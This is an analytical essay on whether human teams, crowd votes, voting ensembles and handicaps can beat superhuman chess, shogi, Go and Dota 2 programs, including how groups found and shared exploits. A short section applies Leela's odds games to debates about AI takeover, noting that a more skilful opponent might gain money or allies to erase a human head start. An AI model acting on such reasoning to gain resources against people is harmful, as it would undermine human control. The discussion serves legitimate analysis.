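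Akara 2010, which combined four programs by voting, beat the professional Ichiyo Shimizu in a public game in October 2010. Hoki and colleagues point out that voting also made the system harder to exploit. A player who knows a weakness in one program can't rely on it if the other three don't share it and outvote the first.

A team of different voters can choose better moves than a team of stronger but identical ones. Marcolino and colleagues illustrate this with five imaginary players and four positions. Two of the players find the best move in three of the positions, and the other three find it in only two. Their strengths are arranged so that three of the five are right in every position, so the vote is always correct. Any number of copies of one of the best players would still fail in one position out of four. Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues (2014) later proved a general version, in which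 a diverse team approaches perfect play as it grows while copies of a single program keep making mistakes. The proof depends on the programs having different biases, which a crowd of people with the same coaches may lack.

Marcolino and colleagues then tested real Go programs on a small board, with 1,000 games for each team. They first checked 100 positions and found that every weaker program was more likely than Fuego, the strongest, to find the best move in at least 17 of them. They took the best move to be the one Fuego chose when given fifty times as long. Against Fuego, a team of six different programs had a winning rate 17 percent higher than Fuego's own and 7 percent higher than that of a team of Fuego copies. If these are percentage points around an even score, they are worth roughly 120 and 50 rating points. The mixed team also beat a version of Fuego that used the extra computing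 power for a single search, so the gain did not come from computing power alone. But when the researchers removed Fuego's library of opening moves, the mixed team's advantage over the copies was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that a mixed team improves on a single strong program is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves on a team of copies of that program.

Spoerer, Ikeda and colleagues (2014), in *Further Investigations of 3-Member Simple Majority Voting for Chess*, found that Stockfish and two weaker chess programs, choosing moves by majority vote, played better than Stockfish alone.

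*An Analysis of Voting Algorithm in Games* (Sato, 2013) discusses an experiment in which Obata and colleagues made many versions of Bonanza by adding random numbers to its assessments. Each version was weaker than Bonanza, but a majority vote among them was stronger. According to Sato, the noise can displace bad choices more easily than good ones. A clearly good move still ranks first when the assessments are slightly off, but a bad move that ranked first by a narrow margin loses its place in many of the copies.

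Sato also describes a method that the mathematician Ingo Althöfer began testing in 1985. Two chess programs each suggest a move, and a human weaker than both chooses between them. The combination played better than either program alone. People can evidently improve play by choosing well among moves they could not have found, which is what most voters in a crowd game have to do.

Choosing well takes time. In a 2010 game against Carlsen, three grandmasters proposed the moves and the public chose among them. The rules in *RAW Chess Challenge* gave voters only a minute and a half, and Carlsen won in 44 moves.

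### Larger crowds have not done better

Nobody has measured a human crowd's rating gain in this way. While he was world champion, Anand drew with a crowd of more than 5,000 Chess.com members. Afterwards, in *World Champ Draws Match vs World!*, Rensch used earlier vote games to estimate the strength of such crowds at somewhere above 2650, the level of a strong grandmaster. That estimate is rough, and Anand was playing nineteen other opponents at the same time. In 2024, playing a single game, he beat a crowd more than ten times as large in 24 moves.

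The table compares four of the big vote games. In each of them the most popular move won, without a second round of voting.

| Opponent | Size of the crowd | Time per move | Coaches | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpov, 1996 | About 250 voters per move | 10 minutes | None reported | 32 moves | Karpov won |
| Anand, 2024 | 68,969 players | About a day | 4 | 24 moves | Anand won |
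| Carlsen, 2025 | 143,000 players | 24 hours | 5 | 32 moves | Draw |
| Levy Rozman, 2025 | 225,054 players | 24 hours | 2 | 41 moves | Rozman won |

Karpov's game lasted four and a half hours, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996). Ten minutes per move left a crowd of strangers little time to organize a discussion. The crowd avoided immediate disaster but played without a plan, much as one would expect of an unorganized vote.

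Anand's opponents had four coaches and much more time than Karpov's, but they lost sooner. Green, in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*, still credits them with a good new opening move. McShane thinks Anand's choice of opening was clever because it led to murky positions with many chances to go wrong. In terms of Condorcet's theorem, Anand looked for positions in which most voters would be mistaken.

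The game against Carlsen began on April 4 and lasted six and a half weeks. It was played as Freestyle Chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns so that neither side can rely on memorized openings. Chess.com's *Announcing* predicted that Carlsen would almost definitely win by a wide margin, but the crowd forced a draw by repeating the position three times. Chess.com counts 32 moves, while The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* counts 33. Carlsen said that after he made some imprecise moves in the opening, the crowd never gave him a chance. After its scare on move 12, the crowd had begun working out replies to his likely moves and agreeing on them before the voting opened, which protected it against split votes and early enthusiasm for a bad move.

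Six months later an even larger crowd lost to Rozman, a popular chess YouTuber and international master, the rank below grandmaster. Chess.com counted 988,000 votes in that game, about 24,000 per move compared with 16,000 against Carlsen. TarjeiJS recounts in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that the crowd kept exchanging pieces and its coaches could not stop it. On move 16 the crowd narrowly avoided a pawn advance that the coaches opposed, but it made the advance on move 17. The coaches won the vote on the next move by 17 votes, but on move 21 the crowd fell into a trap and lost its queen. Mattson, who coached this crowd too, blamed voters who had not followed the team's discussion.

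The largest crowd lost to the weakest of the four opponents, which suggests that size did not matter much at this scale, though single games are limited evidence. Whether the discussion reached enough of the voters seems to have mattered more.

Help from programs is harder to rule out. RFE/RL's report on Karpov's game and Chess.com's articles on the other three explain the voting but mention no rule about chess programs. By 2025 anyone could run a superhuman program on a phone, and some of Carlsen's opponents may have done so. Most probably didn't, at least at the beginning, because more than a third of the voters chose the bishop move on move 5, which a program would have rejected at once.

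Some crowds have used programs openly. The games database Chessgames lists 26 games on its page *The World*, played between 1996 and 2014. The crowds won nine, lost eight and drew nine. Chessgames organized ten of these games itself, and a member explained in 2007 that both sides could use computers in its matches. The site's members won six of the ten and drew four. They beat Gert Jan Timmerman, a former world champion of correspondence chess, in a game that took more than a year. In the sixteen games played elsewhere, crowds won only three and lost eight, though half of the losses were to Karpov, Kasparov and Carlsen. The results don't show how much of the members' success came from their own judgement and how much from their computers, but their opponents could use computers too.

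## Go and chess professionals against superhuman programs: alone, in teams and with a head start

On May 26, 2017, five of the world's strongest Go players teamed up against AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China. Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang had each won a world title. They could talk freely and try out variations on their own board, but they lost. The match is the most direct public test of whether consultation helps against a superhuman program.

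### Five champions against AlphaGo

The team played Black, which moves first in Go. Each side had two and a half hours, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. A player lost a period only by taking longer than 60 seconds over a move. The five consulted on every move, and Zhou, the team leader, placed the stones. Once the main time had run out, Tang took over and played almost on his own.

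The team made 127 moves, so its main time averaged about 71 seconds per move. Some moves need no thought, which leaves more time for the others, but five people comparing variations on a spare board can easily spend ten minutes on one position. Krush and her helpers had a whole night for each move in their 1999 game.

AlphaGo's move 54 surprised the professionals following the game. A little later Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, suggested a move for White in the analysis room, and the others teased him until AlphaGo played it. Tan Xiao, another professional, thought Black would have trouble winning after move 64, about a quarter of the way through. Near the end the team tried a tricky move that might have gained a point or two. AlphaGo gave them much more than that because it was so far ahead that the points made no difference, according to CWI's *AlphaGo*, a web page of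 the program's published games. The team resigned after move 254.

American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017) describes the team's style as very balanced and its mood as light-hearted. Chen told Google (2017) that playing as a team was new and needed a lot of coordination. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going*, however, suggests that playing five against one put more pressure on the champions, and that they never got a chance.

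Five people who have to agree may tend towards a balanced style. A strange move needs a long explanation, and the team rarely had time for one. The teasing of Ke Jie shows how easily a room full of experts can dismiss a good idea, though the team itself didn't dismiss this one. The five had also learned the same theory of the game. Ke Jie had said a few months earlier that, after humans had spent thousands of years improving their tactics, computers were showing them to be completely wrong. If he was right, the team's members shared many errors that discussion could not expose.

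One exhibition game is weak evidence, though. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said the day wasn't really about winning or losing. Interpreting the loss requires knowing how the same players did alone.

### Sixty games in a week

All five had already lost to this version of AlphaGo, which had played online anonymously. Its account, soon named Master, was registered on the Go server Tygem on December 29, 2016, and began beating professionals in about ten games a day. After 30 wins it moved to the server FoxGo and won 30 more. Its opponents included Ke Jie, who lost three times, and the South Korean champion Park Junghwan, who lost five times. Scientific American mentions a possible exception to the streak, but CWI's list gives Master 60 wins in 60 games.

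The games were very fast. Most games on Tygem allowed 20 seconds per move, and players on FoxGo typically had one minute plus three overtime periods of 30 seconds. Nie Weiping, a famous champion of the 1980s, got 60-second periods because of his age. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, confirmed on the last day that Master was a new prototype of AlphaGo. He called the games an unofficial check that the prototype was working as well as the company hoped, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017).

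Many professionals had suspected a program well before that. Yu Bin, head coach of the Chinese team, said Master must be artificial intelligence, according to National Taiwan Normal University. Ke Jie had been told in confidence. Chou Chun-hsun, who lost on the last day, told the Taipei Times (2017) that he was beaten in little more than 40 minutes and realized the moves were not human.

The players had some of what a group needs to find a weakness. They could watch each other's games live and look through the records afterwards, and Gu Li, who co-founded FoxGo, offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to the first person to win. Several players asked for an immediate rematch. But nobody seems to have organized a joint search for weaknesses, and a week of games at 20 or 30 seconds a move left little time for one.

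Their results did not improve. Players resign when they are clearly losing and count points when the game stays close, so the share of games that went to counting is a rough measure of resistance. Seven of the first thirty games and seven of the last thirty went to counting, even though the later opponents were stronger on average and had slightly more time. Chen lost his three games by 5.5, 4.5 and 1.5 points, which looks like progress, but Ke Jie lost his first game by 5.5 points and resigned the next two.

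A narrow loss to AlphaGo may not mean that the game was close. AlphaGo's value network estimates the probability of winning, as Okun explains in a report from Wuzhen, so a ten-point win is worth no more to the program than a half-point win. Ke Jie lost all three games of his match at Wuzhen, the first by half a point. He opened that game with a corner move that AlphaGo favored and human players rarely chose, which *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) describes as playing the program at its own game.

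### What consultation could have changed

The professionals' 60 straight losses suggest that their average chance of beating AlphaGo in a fast game was probably below 5 percent, which corresponds to a rating gap of more than 510 points. If each had had a 5 percent chance of winning, the probability of 60 straight losses would have been 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent.

The best measurement of pooled votes, from the shogi experiment by Hoki and colleagues, is a gain of about 88 points over the best member. If the champions gained as much from consulting, and if the gap was exactly 510 points, their chance at Wuzhen rose from 5 percent to about 8. A gain of 200 points would have raised it to about 14 percent. The team would probably have lost in either case, so the result can't show whether consultation helped a little, a lot or not at all. It does make a very large gain unlikely. (The calculation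 treats the slow game at Wuzhen like the fast ones online. Longer thinking time helps people, but it helps AlphaGo too.)

Nie had said earlier, after commentating on AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, that all the human masters combined could no longer beat the computer (Xinmin Weekly, 2026). The programs have improved a good deal since then. By CWI's account, the later version AlphaGo Zero beat the Master version 89 to 11, which puts it another 363 rating points ahead.

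When a player loses every game, nobody can tell whether the rating gap is 600 points or 1,600. A head start lets the weaker side win some games, and the size of the head start that makes the match even measures the gap.

### Extra stones in Go

In Go the weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones before White's first move. Among amateurs, one stone makes up for a difference of about one rank.

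computer-go.info, a list of matches between people and Go programs, covers the period when programs overtook amateurs but not yet professionals. At a conference in Vancouver in July 2016, amateurs of the sixth rank or above took two stones from the programs Zen, DarkForest and CGI, and won only one of six games. At the same event Chou Chun-hsun gave each of these programs two stones and won all three games, though he lost when he gave Zen three. A top professional was then about as far above the programs as they were above these amateurs.

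A few years later, professionals were taking handicap stones from the programs instead. In January 2018 Ke Jie lost to Fine Art, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, despite a two-stone head start. Lee Sedol ended his career in December 2019 with three games against the South Korean program HanDol. He won the first with two stones, lost the second without any, and lost the third with two. Two stones gave the best players a real chance against these programs but did not clearly make the games even.

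DeepMind said the Master version of AlphaGo was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee. But it measured this in games between the two programs and warned that the advantage did not carry over to human opponents. DeepMind retired AlphaGo after Wuzhen, so nobody found out how many stones a professional would have needed.

### Missing pieces in chess

Chess provides far more data, thanks to Leela Chess Zero, a free program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's method. An early version beat the grandmaster Andrew Tang in even games. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* gives his score as 4 points out of 44. The program therefore outscored him ten to one, which corresponds to a gap of exactly 400 rating points. The current version would hardly ever lose an even game to a person, so its developers let it give odds, which means starting without a knight,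 a rook or a queen.

An ordinary chess program is bad at giving odds. It chooses moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly. When it is a knight down, every move loses against perfect replies, so it has little basis for choosing a complicated move over a simple one. The volunteers first used a setting called Contempt, which makes Leela treat the opponent as weaker and keep the position complicated. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they then trained separate networks for games with missing pieces, which proved much stronger. These networks come closer to a best response against fallible human players than to perfect play.

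The table shows results from 2024 onwards. A speed of 3+2 means each player has three minutes for the game and gains two seconds with every move. Leela's rating lead is the Elo gap that corresponds to its score with the head start in place.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Speed | Leela's score | Leela's rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15+10 | 15–3 | 280 |
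| Knight | Awonder Liang | 3+2 | 8–2 | 241 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 | 338 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 | 130 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3+2 | 44.5–14.5 | 195 |
| Rook | Players rated 2166 on average | 90+30 | 22–9 | 155 |

The Lenderman result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, had expected the missing rook to matter more than it did, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He had also drawn a match of even faster games in which Leela started without its queen.

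The two lowest rows are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and are the most informative. Against top-50 grandmasters Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, which makes 39 + 5.5 = 44.5 points out of 59. Its opponents scored the other 14.5. The ratio of the two scores is 3.07, and the rating gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of that ratio:

400 × log₁₀(44.5/14.5) ≈ 195

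These grandmasters had an average rating of 2714, so in blitz Leela played at a level of about 2909 without one of its rooks, which is higher than any human player's classical rating.

The same head start helps humans far more in slow games. At 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, Leela performed 155 points above opponents who averaged 2166, which puts its level at 2321. That is roughly the strength of a good club champion, hundreds of points below a top grandmaster. It is also about 600 points lower than Leela's level in the faster games, a slightly larger gap than the usual estimate that people play 500 points better at the slower speed.

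Grandmaster Awonder Liang's match in December 2024 shows the same effect in one player. Kaufman explains in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* that it started at 10+5 and that Liang could ask for a different speed after every two games. Playing with an extra knight, he won one game, drew seven and lost six, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). All six losses came in the ten games at 3+2, and none in the four slower games.

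The next month Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster past his best years, played eight classical games over three days with an extra knight. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes a report that Benjamin led 4–3 before the last game, so he at least drew the match. An extra knight is not enough for the world's best players at blitz, but it is roughly enough for an ordinary grandmaster with an hour or more on the clock.

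### Ordinary players and an extra queen

Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) says that even an extra queen is not enough for a significant share of chess enthusiasts, especially in fast games. One player rated about 2100 on Lichess described losing ten games in a row, each time because of what felt like a single silly mistake. A player with extra material only has to avoid serious mistakes, but small error rates add up here too.

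The queen has also become less of an advantage as the networks have improved. When games at queen odds were first offered, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that a player needed a Lichess rapid rating of about 1800 to break even. In March 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps with the project, put the figure at 2550 in blitz at 5+3. The faster games explain only part of the increase. A newer network later beat Jaan Ehlvest, who is now 63 and was once fifth in the world, by three to one in a four-game blitz match at queen odds.

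The published statistics need some care because people choose when to play the program and how seriously to take it. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which sorts games by the player's rating and the missing pieces, suggests that the figures may favour Leela. The developers have begun to offer prizes to attract more serious opponents. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), one of them offered $300 to the first titled player with a blitz rating over 2500 to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive games with a queen against a knight. That challenge had ended by March 20, 2026, when a new one began in which Leela starts without either knight.

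### Pieces, time and advice compared

In March 2025, Kaufman estimated that a player would need a Lichess blitz rating of 3200 to break even with an extra knight, 3050 with an extra rook and 2550 with an extra queen. Magnus Carlsen's rating was 3131. By these estimates, replacing the knight with a rook is worth about 150 points, and replacing it with a queen about 650. For comparison, the shogi programs gained 88 points when they consulted by voting, a little more than half the difference between a knight and a rook.

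The top-50 grandmasters were 195 rating points behind even with an extra rook. Another 88 points would raise their expected score from 25 percent to 35, so they would still lose most of their games. This estimate is generous, because players can't consult properly at three minutes a game.

Slowing the game down would help professionals much more than adding teammates at the same speed, and it would give any teammates time to contribute.

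There appears to be no record of a public vote match against a modern superhuman chess or Go program. Organizers have little reason to stage an even game, because the crowd would almost certainly lose if it played honestly, and if voters secretly consulted programs the match would no longer test people. A chess game in which the program started without a knight would be more interesting. An ordinary grandmaster can compete on roughly equal terms with that advantage in a game of a few hours, so a well-coached crowd with a day per move ought to win.

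### Do resources outweigh skill?

Some people in online debates about AI apply the results of chess games with missing pieces to conflicts outside chess. Leela is far better at chess than any human, but strong players usually beat it when it starts without its queen and they have enough time. Enough extra material therefore seems to make up for a gap in skill. By the same reasoning, a much more intelligent opponent that started with little money, equipment or support would lose to people who had plenty of all three.

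The usual reply is that the rules of chess limit each side's resources. A program that starts without a queen can make up the deficit only by capturing material or promoting a pawn. Outside games, a more skilful player may be able to use its skill to gain resources, such as money or allies, and erase the head start before the decisive contest begins.

This reply weakens the analogy but doesn't prove the opposite, because outside games the weaker side isn't bound by the rules of chess either and can bring in more people or refuse to play. Within chess, the results support only a limited version of the argument. A large enough head start beats superior skill, but the size needed depends on the time control and on how well the program has been trained to exploit human mistakes. An estimate of that size based on Leela's first games at queen odds would have been far too low.

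The rules also don't limit how much players can learn about their opponent. According to computer-go.info, someone who keeps playing the same program can improve by nine stones or more. No team of professionals has gained nearly that much by consulting each other. In 1995 three trainee professionals, each about as strong as a sixth-rank amateur, gave the program HandTalk a head start of 13 stones, and two of them lost. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker amateur, gave it 20 stones and won, after playing many games to look for its weaknesses. He played the commercial version, which may have been slightly weaker. Programs since about 2008 have chosen their moves with more randomness, which makes their weaknesses harder to exploit, but the cyclic attack on KataGo shows that it is still possible.

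## How groups of players find a program's weakness and pass it on

Jean-loup Gailly looked for HandTalk's weaknesses on his own, over many games. A group can divide that work. Many people try something unusual against the program, and most lose. When somebody wins, others play the same way to see whether it works again. If it does, someone writes the method down, and players with enough skill use it to win.

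Different people can do each of these jobs. Someone who finds a winning idea by chance may play too poorly to repeat it, and a skilled player may be able to carry out a plan they would never have thought of.

### How many attempts a search takes

If each of N games has a chance p of revealing a weakness, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is small, this depends almost entirely on pN, the expected number of discoveries. A thousand games with p = 0.001 and ten thousand games with p = 0.0001 both have one expected discovery, and both give about a 63 percent chance of finding a weakness. Reaching 95 percent takes three expected discoveries, or 3,000 games with p = 0.001. With the same p, the sixty games that professionals played against AlphaGo's Master version would have had less than a 6 percent chance of revealing a weakness.

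The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose 1,000 players have only 200 different ideas, and each idea either always works against the program or never does. The group then has only 200 independent attempts, and its chance of success drops from 63 percent to 18 percent. A forum can therefore hurt the search if everyone copies the most popular idea, although it also saves people from repeating what has already failed.

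Having more players doesn't help much if each player's chance p of finding the weakness is practically zero, as it may be for a weakness in Go that takes dozens of odd-looking moves to reach.

### Telling an exploit from a lucky win

An exploit raises the chance of winning for everyone who learns it and can carry it out, whereas a lucky win doesn't change anyone's chances. If a player had a 1 percent chance before a lucky win, he still has a 1 percent chance in the next game, and so does a friend who copies his approach.

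Players can quickly tell a working method from a lucky win by trying it again. Suppose that 1,000 people play a program and each has a 1 percent chance of winning by luck, so about ten of them win. Suppose that an eleventh winner has found a method that works half the time. All eleven then play five more games each in the same way. A lucky winner has about a 0.1 percent chance of winning at least two of the five, while the player with the real method has an 81 percent chance. After these 55 games, the group probably knows which method to keep. If 200 people then learn it and play one game each, they can expect about 100 wins, compared with two by luck.

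But if the operators retrain the program after the first win, the players can't tell whether a failed replay means that the win was a fluke or that the weakness is gone.

### OpenAI's one-against-one bot

In August 2017 OpenAI brought a bot, a program that takes the place of a human player, to The International, the biggest annual Dota 2 tournament. The bot played one against one rather than the usual five against five. A player wins in this format by killing the opponent's character twice or by destroying a tower. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the bot learned the game from scratch by self-play and won under standard tournament rules.

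OpenAI's Dota 2 bot had improved quickly. According to *More on Dota 2* (2017), a tester whose matchmaking rating of 1,500 was lower than most players' reported in May that he was getting better faster than the bot. The bot beat him in early June. In July it barely managed its first win against a semi-professional rated 7,500, higher than 99.99 percent of players, and a month later it played the professionals.

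| Date in August 2017 | Opponent | Opponent's rating | Bot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Blitz, a former professional | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| 7 | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| 7 | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| 9 | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| 10 | SumaiL | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| 10 | SumaiL, against the previous day's version | 8,300 | 1–2 |
| 11 | Dendi, a former world champion | 7,300 | 2–0 |

The bot won 26 of 27 games, excluding SumaiL's games against the older version. OpenAI regarded SumaiL as the best one-on-one player in the world, so the bot was superhuman in that format.

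Pajkatt won his game by buying a magic wand unusually early. A wand stores a charge when an enemy uses an ability nearby, and its owner can spend the charges to regain health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight that it would normally have won, and then healed himself. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an early wand. OpenAI's staff had chosen a few dozen combinations of items for the bot to use in training, and this one wasn't among them. The weakness came from their list, so no amount of self-play with the same list would have removed it.

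OpenAI added Pajkatt's items to the list and kept training the bot. Three days later SumaiL noticed that it had learned to cast its razes, blasts that hit the ground a set distance away, while out of its opponent's sight. An ability used out of sight doesn't charge the opponent's wand, which OpenAI's team hadn't known. The bot may well have learned this because it was now training against opponents that bought wands early, in which case Pajkatt's win made it harder to beat within the week.

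Self-play also removed a weakness that the bot's own copies had found. On the Wednesday, the latest version kept losing a lot of health at the start of each game because it was baiting other copies into attacking it. Further self-play taught the bot to counter this tactic. In the meantime, OpenAI used Monday's version for the opening of the game, and finished combining the two versions twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived.

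The professionals were therefore looking for weaknesses in a program that changed almost daily. Blitz, Pajkatt and CC&C had all agreed that SumaiL would work out how to beat it. SumaiL lost all six games against the new version and called it unbeatable, but he won two out of three against the previous day's version. That could mean a day of training removed a weakness he could exploit. He may also have been lucky or benefited from six games of practice, since three games are too few to tell.

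Players also learned from the bot. The semi-professional who had been testing it surprised Arteezy in a match with a strategy he had learned from it. Arteezy remembered seeing the strategy only once before.

### A thousand games by any means

The bot did worse against the public. OpenAI set it up at an event during the tournament, where players tried everything they could think of to beat it over more than 1,000 games. Valve, the company that makes Dota 2, had 50 decorative costumes for one of the game's characters to give to players who won. The technology site htxt reports that players had claimed them all before the night was over. According to Dot Esports, the winners weren't professionals.

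If the prize games were part of the thousand, visitors won roughly 5 percent of their games or more, which is at least as good as the professionals' one win in 27. Visitors playing normally should have done much worse. The professionals' record implies odds of 26 to 1 against winning. By the Elo formula, players rated 400 points lower would face odds of about 260 to 1, or about four wins in a thousand games. The professionals played too few games for a precise comparison, but fifty wins are far more than luck would explain.

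OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three types. One used the creeps, computer-controlled soldiers that march along a path from each side's base and normally meet in the middle. A player could run behind the bot's towers just as its creeps appeared and get them to chase him. By repeating this, he ended up with dozens of creeps following him around the map. His own creeps, now unopposed, gradually wore down the bot's tower, and he won when it fell, without having to fight the bot.

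The second method used two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, to make the player much faster than the bot at the start of the game. He could then get a first kill quickly, but he still had to use that early lead to get a second.

The third method took real skill. Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 killed the bot at the very beginning by landing three to five razes in a short time. This is closer to ordinary good play than the other two methods, and telling a weaker player about it wouldn't help him much. Leading the creeps away requires an odd idea but probably much less precision, so it could spread further. One of the prize winners wrote on Reddit that the general strategy was to win by taking the first tower, and a player who read that would know most of what to try.

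When the bot trained against copies of itself, the copies had presumably never led each other's creeps around the map. Doing this clumsily wastes time and puts a player behind, so training would discourage it long before the bot became good enough at it to win. A human player who has heard that the trick works is willing to lose a few games while learning it.

OpenAI believed it could fix these weaknesses as it had fixed Pajkatt's, by exposing the bot to them in training. But it was already concentrating on the full five-against-five game, where it didn't consider such tactics exploits because any program would have to cope with strange situations. When OpenAI later opened OpenAI Five to the public, it said it had known that clever strategies could beat the one-against-one bot and wanted to find out how far this was also true of the new program.

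### Strange play often fails

Stories about exploits tend to leave out failed attempts. At the same tournament, the Dota 2 commentator SirActionSlacks tried to distract the bot with his courier, an animal that normally delivers items, but it didn't work.

The retired shogi champion Kunio Yonenaga began both of his games against the program Bonkras with the same unusual king move, which was meant to take the program out of its stored openings. He lost both games, the second in January 2012. This tactic works only if the program plays badly without its stored openings, and Bonkras evidently didn't.

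In 2014 five shogi professionals had a much better opportunity. The organizers of their match series allowed no changes to the five programs after a qualifying tournament in November 2013, and the professionals trained against them before the games in March and April. The programs, which were strong but not clearly superhuman, still won four of the five games. Masayuki Toyoshima won the other, against YSS.

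Keeping a program fixed was clearly not enough. But each professional had a different opponent, so a weakness that one found was of little use to the other four, and the series didn't test what they might have gained from sharing. A game at match speed, with five hours for each side, could also take most of a day. Players can practise faster than that, but they then learn how the program plays when it has less time to think.

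A win in a rematch doesn't always show that the player has found a weakness in the program. Kōhei Funae lost to the program Tsutsukana in April 2013 and beat the same version in December. He may have found a repeatable way to beat it, or he may have won the second of two fairly even games.

### Two testers and a fixed pair of agents

Visitors to the Dota 2 event searched broadly for weaknesses, with many people playing a few games each. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues tested a narrow search by having two people play the same opponents for hours.

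The game was capture the flag, played in the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams start from bases at opposite ends of a map. A player scores by picking up the other team's flag and carrying it home while his own team's flag is still there. A player hit by an opponent's laser-like weapon drops any flag he is carrying and is sent back to his base. After five minutes, the team with more captures wins.

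DeepMind trained 30 agents together by having them play with and against each other on randomly generated maps. This exposes an agent to more styles of play than games against copies of itself would. In a tournament on unfamiliar maps, a pair of human players captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. Humans beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had only a 5 percent chance of winning. But the human players were experienced, not the world's best, so the agents count as strong rather than superhuman.

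The researchers looked for exploits by having two professional game testers play a pair of agents that didn't change. Unlike the agents, the testers could talk to each other freely. After twelve hours of practice, the testers won 25 percent of their games and drew 6.3 percent. Counting a draw as half a win, they scored about 28 percent, which corresponds to a rating about 160 points below the agents'. This was far better than the human pairs did in the tournament, but the testers may have been better than those players to begin with, so the result doesn't show how much the practice helped. The sample may also have been small, since four wins and one draw in sixteen games would give the same percentages.

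The testers did better on a single, particularly complex map that the agents had not trained on. They needed only six hours to beat the agents there, according to IEEE Spectrum, which cites a supplement that DeepMind gave to journalists. They studied the map, identified the routes that the agents preferred, and worked out how to avoid them.

Avoiding the agents' routes probably also meant avoiding fights at close range, where people were at a clear disadvantage. By one measure, the agents reacted to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, while humans took 559. The agents hit their target 80 percent of the time and humans 48 percent. Humans had the advantage at long range, where they made 17 percent of their hits, compared with 0.5 percent for the agents. So the testers had to arrange the game so that speed and accuracy mattered less, but they didn't have to surpass the agents in either.

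Part of the testers' improvement may have come from learning the map rather than the agents' habits. The testers played on it for six hours, while the agents started every game with no memory of earlier ones. A fair check would have been to have the testers then play against two good human players who had never seen the map. If the testers had beaten them just as easily, knowledge of the map would explain most of the result. The agents' fixed routes must have helped somewhat, though, since the testers deliberately planned around them.

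### Why some searches succeed

The Quake III results suggest that a fixed program is much easier to exploit when the same situations recur. On random maps, the testers could carry over general knowledge, but not a plan for a particular corridor. Dota 2 always uses the same map, with the towers and creeps in the same places, so a visitor could copy another visitor's route exactly. Chess, shogi and Go also start from a fixed position, but a program that varies its moves can reach a new position before an opponent can use a prepared idea, unless the idea works in many positions.

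Short games also help, because two testers can play up to twelve games of capture the flag in an hour and learn from each one right away. Twelve games at the pace of the 2014 shogi series would take more than a week. A group can make up for slow games by having more people play at once, but then each person gets less practice at using what the others discover.

Finally, the players need a reason to try strange ideas and to share the ones that work. A professional on stage risks looking foolish if an odd plan fails, while a visitor to the Dota 2 event lost nothing by trying one. The prizes may also have mattered. When Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan for beating Master, only the first winner could collect, so anyone with a promising idea had good reason to keep it secret. Valve offered 50 prizes, so a player who had already won one could tell everyone else in the room how he did it without losing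 anything.

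## OpenAI Five Arena: thousands of teams against one fixed program

In April 2019 OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five, its program for the five-against-five game Dota 2. Over a long weekend, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against it and won 42. The program stayed fixed and players could share what they learned during the event, so together they had a better chance of finding a way to win than they did against the 2017 bot, which changed constantly. One team found a way to win ten games in a row, but hardly any other team won twice.

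Two teams of five play Dota 2 on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes guarded by towers. Players earn gold, mostly by killing creeps, and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes. The Computer History Museum's *Playing Games With AI* (2022) likens Dota 2 to a mixture of chess and basketball.

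### Losses in 2018, wins in 2019

OpenAI Five could still be beaten eight months earlier. On August 5, 2018, it played three games against a team of very strong players, four of them with professional experience. It won the first two in less than 25 minutes each. For the third, OpenAI asked the audience to choose the program's heroes, and the audience deliberately chose a bad combination. Before play began, the program's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9 percent. According to OpenAI (2018), the estimate later climbed to 17 percent, but the program lost after 36 minutes.

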